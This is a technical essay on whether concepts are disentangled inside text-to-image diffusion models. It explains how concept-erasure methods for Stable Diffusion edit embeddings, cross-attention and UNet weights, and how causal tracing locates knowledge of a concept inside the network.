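# Are Concepts Separable Inside Text-to-Image Models? The Disentanglement Assumption Behind Concept Erasure

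## What concept erasure assumes about the model

Concept erasure is a group of techniques that change a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws one chosen thing, called the target concept, but still draws everything else. The target concept can be anything that a user can request in a prompt and a viewer can recognize in the picture, such as an object, an artist's style, a real person or an attribute like nudity. Most of the methods date from 2023 or later, and most were built for Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly released weights.

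Every erasure method has to remove a concept without damaging its neighbors, which are different concepts close to it in meaning or appearance. A model that has lost horses, for example, should still draw donkeys, even though the two look similar. Whether an edit can achieve this depends on how the model represents the two concepts. Researchers call concepts disentangled if changing one leaves the other alone, and entangled if it does not; both come in degrees. Concept erasure works cleanly only to the extent that concepts are disentangled.

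### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The prompt "a horse in a field" passes through all three.

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, here one per word, and adds a start marker and an end marker. The text encoder always takes 77 positions, so 70 padding positions follow. In version 1.4 the padding repeats the end marker, as Kim and No (2026) explain in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images, and it turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding. The encoder is causal, so each position takes in information only from itself and the positions before it. The embedding at "horse"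 therefore contains nothing about the field, while the embeddings at "field", the end marker and all the padding have taken in information about the horse. CLIP's training optimized only the embedding at the end marker, as a summary of the whole caption, but the denoiser receives all 77 embeddings and can get information about the horse from 75 of them.

The denoiser is a UNet, a network of about 860 million parameters that first shrinks and then re-expands its input. It works on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the autoencoder shortens each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved diffusion into this smaller grid to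 save computation. Generation starts from a grid of random noise. The UNet predicts the noise in the grid, and a sampler removes some of it. These two steps repeat, 50 times in the model card's evaluations, and then the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into a picture. Inside the UNet, each image position has a vector of many more than four numbers, and each coordinate of that vector is called a channel.

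Words enter the UNet through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues give the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from the image, one for each position. Separate learned matrices turn the token embeddings into the keys K and values V, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax turns the 77 scores at each image position into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the values for that position. A token therefore has influence where its key gives it a large weight, and its value determines what it contributes there.

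Suppose a position in the middle of the picture gives weight 0.6 to "horse" and 0.4 to all other tokens together. If an edit changes the key so that "horse" gets no weight there, the softmax scales up the other tokens' weights by a factor of 2.5, so an edit aimed at one word also changes what the others contribute.

The weights that one token receives across all positions form its attention map. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these maps for Google's Imagen and found that the map for "bear" concentrated on the bear's pixels. When they reused the maps from the prompt "lemon cake" but changed the kind of cake in the text, the new cake kept the layout of the original.

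At each step the sampler also runs the UNet twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

guided prediction = without prompt + α × (with prompt − without prompt)

The guidance scale α is above 1; the sample code on the model card sets it to 7.5.

### What erasure is for, and how researchers score it

Stable Diffusion first came with a filter for explicit images, which anyone with the code could switch off. Its developers then trained version 2.0 on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They tested the models on 4,703 prompts likely to lead to inappropriate images. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 produced 417. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reduced version 1.4's count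 to 134 without retraining the model from scratch. ESD changes the model's weights, so every copy of the edited model includes the change. They were also concerned about artists, because a prompt that names a living painter can produce passable imitations of that painter's work.

ESD reverses classifier-free guidance. A copy of the UNet learns to answer the target's name with

new prediction = without prompt − η × (with prompt − without prompt)

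where the original, frozen model supplies both terms on the right and η sets the strength. The name "horse" now pushes the picture away from horses.

The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts erasure methods into three levels by where they intervene. Some methods alter the token embeddings. Others work on cross-attention, either by suppressing the target concept's attention map or by rewriting the matrices that produce keys and values, sometimes with a closed-form edit (a weight change computed directly from a formula). The deepest methods prune, mask or retrain features inside the UNet.

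The choice of which weights to tune affects how widely the erasure spreads. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by tuning only the cross-attention weights, the style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. Tuning the remaining UNet weights instead also removed aspects of his style from many other artists' pictures. This wider effect is useful for erasing nudity, because prompts often produce it without naming it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that tuning the weights outside cross-attention removed nudity far better than tuning cross-attention alone.

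Two basic measures of erasure are how often the target disappears and how often a classifier still recognizes the concepts that were meant to stay. Gandikota and colleagues measured both for ten easily identified classes from the image collection ImageNet. They erased one class at a time, generated 500 images of every class, and counted how many images a classifier assigned to the class named in the prompt.

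| Erased class | Target recognized, before → after | Other nine classes recognized, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

Erasing the French horn worked almost completely, but it also reduced the other classes' accuracy by a third. Churches mostly survived, as the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. The nine kept classes are not closely related to the erased one. A chain saw and a tench (a freshwater fish) have little in common with a French horn, so the average loss of 15 points reflects general damage to the model and is only weak evidence about the donkey problem.

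The same team varied the strength η while erasing nudity. At η = 1, the method removed 83% of cases and reduced classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3, the figures were 88% and 14%. Raising η to 10 increased removal only to 92%, but increased the accuracy loss to 34%.

Scores also depend on the prompts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, who call the two measures unlearning accuracy and retain accuracy, give "a jockey at the racetrack" as a prompt that can bring back an erased horse without naming it. This is leakage, and a test that only ever asks for "a horse" will miss it. Damage to concepts that should have stayed is collateral damage. (Readers of the literature should also watch the labels: the "Erasure Success Rate" in Xie and colleagues' survey counts images still classified as the target, so a lower rate is better.)

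### The assumption

Xie and colleagues state outright what most papers leave unsaid. Erasure methods, they write, typically assume that concepts are "at least partially disentangled within the model's internal representations". They break this down by component:

- Token embeddings often occupy distinct semantic subspaces. A subspace here is a set of directions in the 768-dimensional embedding space, and if horse has its own, a method can remove that part of an embedding and keep the rest.
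- Cross-attention maps align words with regions of the image, so a method can find where "horse" acts and suppress it there.
- Feature maps in the UNet encode visual attributes along dedicated channel patterns, so a method can silence the channels that belong to the target.

The survey presents these as empirical tendencies, using words like "often" and "tends to". But the works it cites alongside them are erasure methods, and a method's success is weak evidence for the assumptions that inspired it. For example, ESD erased French horns without showing that the network represents them separately from other concepts.

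The three claims also fall short of what erasure needs. Under the claim about attention maps, for example, the word "horse" should align with the animal in "a horse in a field", and "donkey" should align with the animal in "a donkey in a field". Both maps may be accurate and cover the same part of the picture. They help locate the animal but don't separate a horse from a donkey.

The survey's introduction says concept erasure assumes that concepts lie in distinct subspaces, "enabling their targeted suppression without affecting unrelated outputs", but it gives no argument for that last step. Distinct subspaces are not enough by themselves, as a small calculation will show. The survey later lists entanglement among the field's open problems, with the example of a method meant to erase English springer spaniels that damages the model's images of dogs in general. Wang and colleagues go further,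 arguing that erasure methods implicitly treat concepts as localized and independently suppressible, and that this assumption fails wherever concepts overlap. By their measure, "horse" overlaps heavily with other concepts and "castle" much less.

### Four claims in one word

"Disentangled" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. In the table below, a concept's direction is the vector that points from activations without the concept towards activations with it.

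| Claim | For horse and donkey | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something in the activations reveals whether a horse is present | Train a classifier on the activations |
| Linear discrimination | A weighted sum of coordinates, with a cutoff, tells horse from donkey | The same, with donkeys as the negative examples |
| Orthogonality | The direction of horse is at right angles to that of donkey | Measure the cosine between the two, which should be zero |
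| Independent editing | The model stops drawing horses and draws donkeys as before | Make the edit, then generate both |

Independent editing is the only one of the four that concept erasure is meant to achieve. The other three are easier to measure, which is probably why papers cite them so often as support.

Detection is the weakest kind of evidence, because a classifier trained on a network's activations, known as a probe, may pick up information that the network never uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction, if any, the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested this in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked internal features by their weight in a probe for truthfulness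 and again by their effect on the model's answers, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features shared by both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features important only in the probe and 1% for random features. An image generator may behave differently, but a probe that finds "horse" in a UNet may also be detecting information that the UNet doesn't use.

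Linear discrimination looks much closer to what erasure needs because it also takes donkey into account, but it still falls short, as a two-dimensional example can show. Let horse be the vector (1, 0) and donkey the vector (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The dot product with their difference, horse minus donkey, easily tells them apart, giving +0.2 for horse and −0.2 for donkey. Even if individual examples scatter around these vectors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, a cutoff at zero misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand.

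Now erase horse in the obvious way, by removing from every vector its component along (1, 0). Horse becomes zero, as intended. Donkey becomes

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)

and has lost 40% of its length. It also points elsewhere, 53 degrees away from where it started. In general a neighbor at cosine c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length: 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5, but only 0.31 at 0.95. Whether the remnant still produces a donkey is up to the layers that come after.

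Erasure methods do make this edit. AdaVD, a method that changes value vectors while the image is being generated, replaces the value vector v of each prompt token with

v − δ (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) t

where t is the value vector recorded for the target, the angle brackets are dot products, and δ is a gate that opens as v and t come to point the same way. With δ at 1 this is exactly the subtraction above. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, object that t holds more than the target. The vector for a cartoon character also contains what cartoon characters share, and the one for a celebrity contains much of what makes any face a face.

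Removing a different direction can spare donkey. If the editor removes the component along (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to donkey, donkey stays unchanged and horse becomes (0.64, 0.48), which is donkey at 0.8 of its length. So two concepts do not have to be orthogonal for an edit to one to spare the other, as long as the editor knows which neighbor to spare.

Upman and colleagues' own method, CARE, follows this idea. It collects value vectors for a small set of concepts to keep and weakens the parts of t that they share. When they erased Snoopy, pictures of Mickey Mouse changed less under CARE than under AdaVD, with a Fréchet distance (a measure of how far two sets of images differ) of 4.43 against 5.72. However, they copied the AdaVD figures from earlier work instead of rerunning the method. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again preserved SpongeBob better but removed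 Mickey less completely. The match between Mickey prompts and the resulting images was 22.55 under CARE and 19.93 under AdaVD, compared with 26.57 for the untouched model.

The remedy stops working as the list of neighbors grows. Add zebra to the example, at (0.8, −0.6). A linear rule can still pick out horse, since only horse has a first coordinate above 0.9, but no linear edit can erase horse and leave both neighbors unchanged. Horse is the sum of donkey and zebra divided by 1.6, so any matrix that preserves donkey and zebra also preserves horse. A nonlinear edit could erase horse alone, for instance by changing only embeddings very close to it, but might miss prompts that describe a horse in a slightly different way. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, so two neighbors will not normally cause this problem, but a model's owner wants to keep many thousands of concepts.

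*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a similar picture to criticize the idea that concepts have independent directions. Three concepts in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so changing one affects the others. The paper also points out that the theory behind that idea guarantees right angles only under a suitably chosen inner product, which defines how angles are measured, so an ordinary cosine of zero, or of 0.8, may not be the relevant number.

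Even if two concepts' directions were at exact right angles, this would show that the concepts are separate only at the layer where the angle was measured. Softmaxes and other nonlinear steps in later layers can mix them again. For this reason, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests independence by intervention and does not accept correlational scores as proof. The experiments used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Adjusting the feature for one concept changed that concept as expected, but it also significantly shifted the readings for unrelated concepts.

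## Text embeddings: concept subspaces, and concepts spread over the whole prompt

Early word embeddings gave every word one fixed vector, and "king" minus "queen" came close to "man" minus "woman", so one direction seemed to represent sex across many words. If text-to-image models have the same structure, an editor could find the directions for a concept and remove them from the prompt's embedding. There is good evidence for such structure, but most of it concerns broad variables like style or species, whereas erasure has to separate one species from another.

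### Concept Algebra: subspaces in the denoiser's output

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest mathematical account. They use "concept" to mean a variable with several possible values, such as sex, species or artistic style. A prompt specifies some of these variables and leaves others open, as "a nurse" specifies the profession but not the sex. They therefore treat each prompt as a probability distribution over the values of each variable.

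They then look for a representation of prompts in which two variables, Z and W, simply add up whenever a prompt sets them independently:

Rep(Z, W) = Rep_Z(Z) + Rep_W(W)

The first term always lies in one vector space and the second in another. These are the concepts' subspaces. If Z is style and W is subject matter, changing the style changes only the first term.

The representation they choose is the score:

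s(y) = ∇_y log p(y | prompt)

Here y is the noisy image and p is the probability density of images for that prompt. The score is the direction in which a small change to y raises its probability fastest. It is the UNet's noise prediction, apart from a factor that depends only on the denoising step. So the subspaces of Concept Algebra lie in the combined output of the text encoder and the UNet, not in the CLIP embedding. For a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion, this output has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 coordinates. The method's findings are evidence about how the model responds to a prompt, and only indirectly about how any one component stores a concept.

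Two concepts get separate subspaces under a condition that the paper calls causal separability. The image must split into a part that depends only on Z, a part that depends only on W, and a remainder that depends on neither, and these parts must combine reversibly into the whole picture. The density is then a product:

p(y | z, w) = p(y_Z | z) × p(y_W | w) × (terms without z or w)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of that sum is the sum of the terms' gradients, which gives the additive form. The condition fails for sex and species. A buck has antlers and a man does not, so no part of a picture shows maleness independently of species.

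To find a subspace, the user writes prompts that differ only in the concept. For sex, "a man" and "a woman" are enough, and the difference between their two scores spans a line. A concept with L values needs at most L − 1 dimensions. With P as the projection onto the subspace, the edit is

new score = (I − P) × (score of original prompt) + P × (score of reference prompt)

For example, "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always gives a man. Replacing only the sex component with the one from "a person" gives both male and female mathematicians. But the subspace depends on y, so the method must recompute it for every image at every denoising step, and it provides no fixed direction that could be deleted once from the model's weights.

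The main experiment paired seven styles with seven unlikely subjects, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared three images for each of the 49 pairs and judged how well each image kept both style and content. They preferred Concept Algebra in 47.6% of cases, direct prompting in 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's score without any projection in 16.4%. They rejected all three in the remaining 19.8%. The preference for Concept Algebra is clear, but some of its advantage may come from the fact that the style edit also used only the original prompt for the first 20% of the steps to preserve the content.

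Wang, Gui and colleagues also tested a case where their condition fails. They computed a "sex" direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and tried to use it to change the nurse in a portrait into a man, but the edit did not work. This is a single example, but their theory predicted the failure, and it suggests that a direction found in one context may not mean the same thing in another.

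"Horse" and "donkey" are two values of one variable, species, so they share a subspace. The theorem gives conditions under which species can vary independently of style or background, but it does not show that "horse" and "donkey" have separate subspaces.

### Ideal words: sums inside the CLIP embedding

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, looked for additive structure in CLIP's text embeddings themselves. They took families of phrases such as {red, blue, green} × {bike, house} and tried to write each embedding as

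u(red bike) ≈ u₀ + u(red) + u(bike)

The vector u₀ is the average embedding of the whole family, and u(red) is the average embedding of all the red phrases, minus u₀. These vectors give the closest additive approximation to the original embeddings. The team calls them ideal words because they are not the embeddings of any real word. The approximation is exact only if the vector from "red bike" to "blue bike" is the same as the vector from "red house" to "blue house". For CLIP's probability model, this is equivalent to the color giving no further information about the object once the image is known.

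Real embeddings come fairly close. The team used two collections of labels: MIT-States, with 245 objects and 115 adjectives, and UT Zappos, with 12 types of shoe in 16 variants. The table gives average squared distances.

| Squared distance | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| From an embedding to its ideal-word sum | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| From an embedding to the average of its two real words | 0.43 | 0.51 |
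| Between two original embeddings | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The error is less than a third of the typical distance between two phrases, which is small enough for some purposes. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with candidate captions, and on MIT-States, 360 ideal words could replace 28,175 of these captions. Accuracy on adjective-object pairs rose from 7.7% to 11.5% with the ideal words, but on UT Zappos it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

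Some of this structure comes from shared words rather than meaning. A text encoder with random weights also produced roughly additive embeddings, because phrases like "red bike" and "red house" share a word. The set king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl is more telling because it repeats no words, and its embeddings showed the regular pattern with the trained encoder but not with the random one.

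Trager's group also used ideal words to remove a variable, which is closer to erasure. They averaged CLIP's caption embeddings over land and water backgrounds to stop the background from influencing whether CLIP classified a bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, but was still 23 points below average. Averaging over gender in the same way almost removed its influence on hair color classification, cutting the corresponding gap from 14.9 to 1.6 points.

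The approximation fails where words change each other's meaning, and it is measurably worse for families that contain idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "house" influences the meaning of "green" in "a photo of a green house". An ideal word for green, averaged over several objects, gives a house that is green in color, but when the team computed "green" from "house" alone and amplified it, the picture became more like a greenhouse. So the vector for "green" depends on which objects went into the average. Adding a third variable for the setting worked for "on the beach" and "on a street", but gave poor images for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

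Even with better averages, removing the horse can also remove the donkey, because the ideal words for the values of one variable always add up to zero. In a family with only two animals, u(horse) = −u(donkey), so the two vectors lie on the same line. Removing that line from both prompts leaves only u₀ plus the setting, and the prompts no longer specify which animal the user wanted. In a larger family, the vectors need not all lie on one line, but they still describe each animal relative to the others. To erase only the horse, an editing method also needs to detect whether a prompt contains a horse and leave donkey prompts unchanged.

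### Principal components: what a "cat subspace" contains

A third approach finds subspaces statistically. In *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) wanted to sell restricted versions of a model, such as a "cat edition" that draws cats whatever the user asks for. They filled a template with 9 subjects, 21 verbs, 8 prepositions and 21 objects, which gave 3,528 prompts for each subject. They joined each prompt's 77 token embeddings into one vector of 59,136 numbers and compressed it to 13,000. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Only 27 components for tigers and 34 for men were enough to cover 95% of the variance.

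The cat edition projects any prompt onto the cat subspace and restores the vector's original length, so a prompt for a dog on the grass produces a cat on the grass. The team compared each image with two captions, the original and one with the subject replaced, and converted CLIP's two matching scores into probabilities. The replaced caption's average probability ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. The lowest average came from the man edition when given prompts about boys. Man and boy are similar concepts, and CLIP may also be poor at distinguishing them in images. Subspaces for verbs (0.80 to 0.90) and objects (0.68 to 0.92) worked less reliably.

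The low dimension is real, but it partly reflects a small vocabulary and a rigid template. More importantly, the experiment tests how well a subspace keeps a concept. The cat subspace has to contain the grass, the chair and the sleeping as well, or the edited picture would lose them. The dog subspace has to contain them too, so the two overlap heavily. This makes the cat subspace unsuitable for erasing cats, even though it works for cat edits, because removing everything in it from a prompt would also remove much of the scene.

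### How a concept leaves its own word

All three approaches treat a prompt or an image as a whole. Many erasure methods instead look for the target at its own token. This is difficult because the text encoder's self-attention layers copy information from each word into the positions after it. Causal tracing locates a concept more narrowly inside CLIP's encoder, but the denoiser receives only the encoder's final output, after this copying.

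*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can produce an object from either the embedding of its word or the end-of-text embeddings, meaning those at the end marker and the padding. The prompt "a man without glasses" tends to produce a man with glasses. Setting only the embedding at "glasses" to zero did not remove them, and neither did setting only the end-of-text embeddings to zero. Zeroing both did remove the glasses, but often changed other parts of the picture too.

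They showed this with example images and gave no counts. Zeroing is also a crude intervention. It sets the embedding's key and value to zero, but the softmax still gives its position some weight, so the layer's output shrinks in a way that did not occur during the UNet's training. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless both places carry information about glasses.

The end-of-text embeddings also repeat each other. In a test on 100 images, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix of some 70 end-of-text embeddings with an approximation that had, on average, a rank of 7.83, or about eight independent directions, and the pictures hardly changed. To suppress an unwanted object, they put its embedding and the end-of-text embeddings into one matrix and weakened the matrix's strongest directions. This alone lowered an object detector's score for the object only from 0.451 to 0.367. Also adjusting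 the embeddings during generation to change the attention maps lowered it to 0.132. The strongest shared directions also encode the rest of the prompt, and the team had to add a separate term to protect the content the user wanted.

The embeddings of ordinary words also pick up information from earlier words. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, encoded "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" for Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger model, then gave the UNet only the embedding at "dog". A detector's score for sunglasses over 100 images was 69.6%, although the sunglasses belonged to the cat. The score was 75.0% with only the end-of-text embeddings and 22.6% with the complete prompt. The paper does not explain why the complete prompt scored so much lower. I would not read these figures as shares of influence,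 but they show that the embedding at "dog" contained information about the sunglasses mentioned before it.

*Padding Tone* (2025) separates the end marker from the padding and avoids the problem with zeros. It replaces either the words or the padding of a real prompt with "clean" embeddings, which come from encoding a prompt made entirely of padding. The end marker is evidently grouped with the words. The test used 500 prompts with ten images each. The table gives the kernel inception distance between the resulting images and those from the complete prompt (lower is closer).

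| Model | Text encoder | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP, not trained further | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| LDM | BERT, trained with the image generator | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | LLaMA, adapted to the image generator | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In Stable Diffusion 2, the end marker contributes a great deal and the padding almost nothing. When the authors kept only the end marker's embedding, the match between image and prompt was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the complete prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 0.30 and 0.34. They attribute this concentration of information in the end marker to CLIP's training, so it is a property of CLIP encoders.

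Concepts can also spread across the prompt in encoders other than CLIP. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding reproduced the picture better than the words did, and the first fifth of the padding carried the most information. The padding matters there because training adapted the encoder to image generation with the padding included. T5, the main encoder in some newer models, behaves differently from both.

*Padding Tone* did not test Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its results do not necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues. In that version the padding repeats the end marker, so each padding position can form a similar summary of the prompt. Most erasure papers edit this version, so it would be risky to apply the finding that padding is idle to them.

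### Removing "horse" from one prompt

Take "a horse in a field" in Stable Diffusion 1.4 again. Suppose an editor lets the encoder process the whole prompt and then replaces the embedding at "horse" with a neutral one.

| Position | Number | Can it still carry the horse? |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker and first "a" | 2 | No, they come before the word |
| "horse" | 1 | No, the editor has replaced it |
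| "in", "a", "field" | 3 | Yes |
| End marker | 1 | Yes, as part of its summary of the caption |
| Padding | 70 | Yes, through the same kind of summary |

That leaves 74 embeddings that can carry information about the horse. The causal encoder guarantees that they can, but how much each one does carry has to be measured. The glasses experiment suggests that the end marker and padding together carry enough to draw the object. The number of embeddings that can carry the concept also depends on word order. In "a field with a horse", no word follows "horse", so only the end marker and padding, 71 positions in total, can still carry it.

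Replacing the embedding of "horse" with that of "donkey" has the same weakness, because the denoiser still receives traces of "horse" at up to 74 other positions. The editor could replace all 75 embeddings with those from "a donkey in a field", but that is effectively the same as typing a different prompt.

Zeroing the 74 remaining embeddings is no better, because they also encode the field. The editor has to remove the horse from each embedding and leave the rest, which is possible only if the contributions of the horse and the field are additive. Hu and colleagues found some support for this in Stable Diffusion XL. They added the embeddings for "hat", at both the object's position and the end-of-text positions, to those for "dog", and the model drew a dog with a hat. Subtraction could remove objects in the same way. Like the glasses experiment, this evidence comes from selected images.

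### Semantic Surgery: subtracting from the whole prompt

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, built an erasure method on this kind of subtraction. It leaves the model's weights alone and changes the complete sequence of token embeddings before the denoiser receives it:

e′ = e − ρ (e_target − e_empty)

Here e is the embedding of the user's prompt, e_target that of a prompt naming the target, and e_empty that of an empty prompt. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly the target is present. To compute it, the method takes the cosine α between e and the difference in brackets, and then

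ρ = sigmoid((α − β) / γ)

The threshold β varies with the task, and γ is 0.02. When the cosine is 0.02 above β, ρ is 0.73, and when it is 0.06 above, ρ is 0.95. The method works as a detector followed by a subtraction, because it makes no change when ρ is below 0.5, which happens whenever the cosine is below β.

Subtracting from every position deals with the copies that a one-word edit misses, but the positions don't match perfectly. If the target prompt is "horse", the word comes right after the start marker, but in "a horse in a field" it comes one place later. The prompts line up much better in the last 70 of the 77 positions, where both contain only padding, so much of the effect probably comes from there.

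Xiong and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For objects, they erased the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection one at a time. They compared the method with several that change the model's weights, including Receler and MACE. The percentages show how often a detector found the class requested in the prompt, averaged over the ten erasures.

| | Original model | Receler | MACE | Semantic Surgery |
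|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased class, simple prompts | 99.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Erased class, paraphrased prompts | 87.2 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Other nine classes | 87.3 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 85.6 |

The paraphrases test for leakage, with prompts like "a sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane.

The object test also used a visual feedback loop. The system generates an image, runs a detector on it, and if the target is still visible, computes a new subtraction and generates again. The table therefore measures the combined effect of the embedding edit and the detector. The nudity results do too. With the method, images from 4,703 prompts contained one exposed body part in total, compared with 751 for the original model.

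The team did not use the loop in the tests on artists and celebrities. After they erased 100 artists, the score for how well images matched those artists' names fell from 29.63 to 20.75, while the score for 100 other artists barely changed, from 28.90 to 28.84. After they erased 100 celebrities, a face recognizer identified the erased celebrities in about 0.5% of images and 100 others in about 93.6%.

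These strong results show that whole-prompt embeddings contain enough information to recognize a target, even among many similar names. They are weaker evidence that the target can be removed without disturbing its neighbors. On 30,000 ordinary captions, the version with 100 artists erased had exactly the same image-quality and caption-matching scores as the original model, probably because the detector found no erased artist in those captions and the method did nothing. Good retention on a prompt about a donkey may likewise mean only that the method was correctly not applied.

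A prompt that contains both concepts, such as "a horse next to a donkey", is harder. The detector has to fire, and the subtraction has to remove the horse from embeddings that also describe the donkey. None of the retention scores above isolates this case. Of the four claims about disentanglement, they mostly test whether the method can tell concepts apart, and only to a limited extent whether it can edit one independently when both are present.

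Averages can also hide damage to a closely related class. When the team erased automobiles, average accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, which include trucks, fell from 87.6% to 79.8%. That could reflect a 70-point drop on trucks alone or smaller drops across several classes. When the team erased airplanes or cats, accuracy on the other classes did not change.

The method is designed to account for overlap between concepts. If a user wants to erase both gulls and sparrows, subtracting a vector for each would twice remove the features that birds share. Xiong and colleagues instead encode the two names together, as one comma-separated prompt, and subtract a single vector. This avoids the double subtraction but still removes shared bird features, which are needed to depict a robin mentioned in the same prompt.

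The method includes a feedback loop because removing a concept from the text embedding does not always keep it out of the image. For example, a prompt about a road may still produce trees because the UNet has learned that the two go together. The loop then subtracts "trees" from the prompt, even if the prompt never mentioned them, to counteract this association.

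## Causal tracing: where knowledge of a concept sits

Editing the prompt's embeddings doesn't change the model's weights, so the UNet keeps whatever it has learned about roads and trees. Removing a concept from the weights requires knowing which layers to change, and causal tracing is a method for finding them. It comes from research on language models, where it suggested that the model recalls facts in a few neighboring layers in the middle of the network. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion.

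### Corrupt, restore, measure

Take the prompt "a photo of a dog in a forest". The method has four steps:

1. Generate the image as usual and record the output of every layer at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of "dog" and generate again. The dog disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the output of one layer with its recorded output from the clean run, at every denoising step.
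4. Use CLIP to score how well the new image matches the original caption.

The last two steps are repeated for each of the UNet's 70 layers and each of the text encoder's 24. The effect of a layer is

effect = | CLIP score of restored image − CLIP score of corrupted image |

The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so the team could rank layers by the first score alone. To set a cutoff for causal layers, people looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the faithful ones. The cutoff was the lowest average score among the layers that passed, so the number of layers counted as causal depends partly on this small sample.

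### Many layers in the UNet, one in the text encoder

The team traced four kinds of attribute, and the table lists one causal layer for each. Self-attention layers, which appear in both the UNet and the encoder, pass information between image positions.

| Attribute | Example | Prompts | A UNet layer that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a vase in a room | 168 | A residual (convolutional) block in the second shrinking stage |
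| Style | an airplane in the style of Van Gogh | 560 | The first self-attention layer |
| Color | a blue car | 560 | A feedforward layer in the second shrinking stage |
| Action | a giraffe eating | 56 | The cross-attention layer in the middle block |

Causal layers were spread throughout the UNet, most densely in the half that re-expands the image. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions, and the middle cross-attention layer restored only actions. This is some evidence that style and subject matter depend on partly different layers, which would help with erasing a painter's style while keeping the subjects he painted. It doesn't show whether one object can be separated from another, such as dogs from cats, because the map for objects pools all the objects.

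Most cross-attention layers were not causal, even though the prompt enters the UNet through them. The test itself may partly explain this. A residual block's output includes its input, so restoring that output also restores what earlier layers contributed. A cross-attention layer's output contains only what that layer adds to its input, and restoring it leaves the other cross-attention layers still receiving a corrupted prompt.

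Basu and colleagues also replaced the entire prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored layer. In the images they show, restoring the residual block from the table still brought the object back. By that point, the image activations evidently carry enough information to draw the object without further input from the text.

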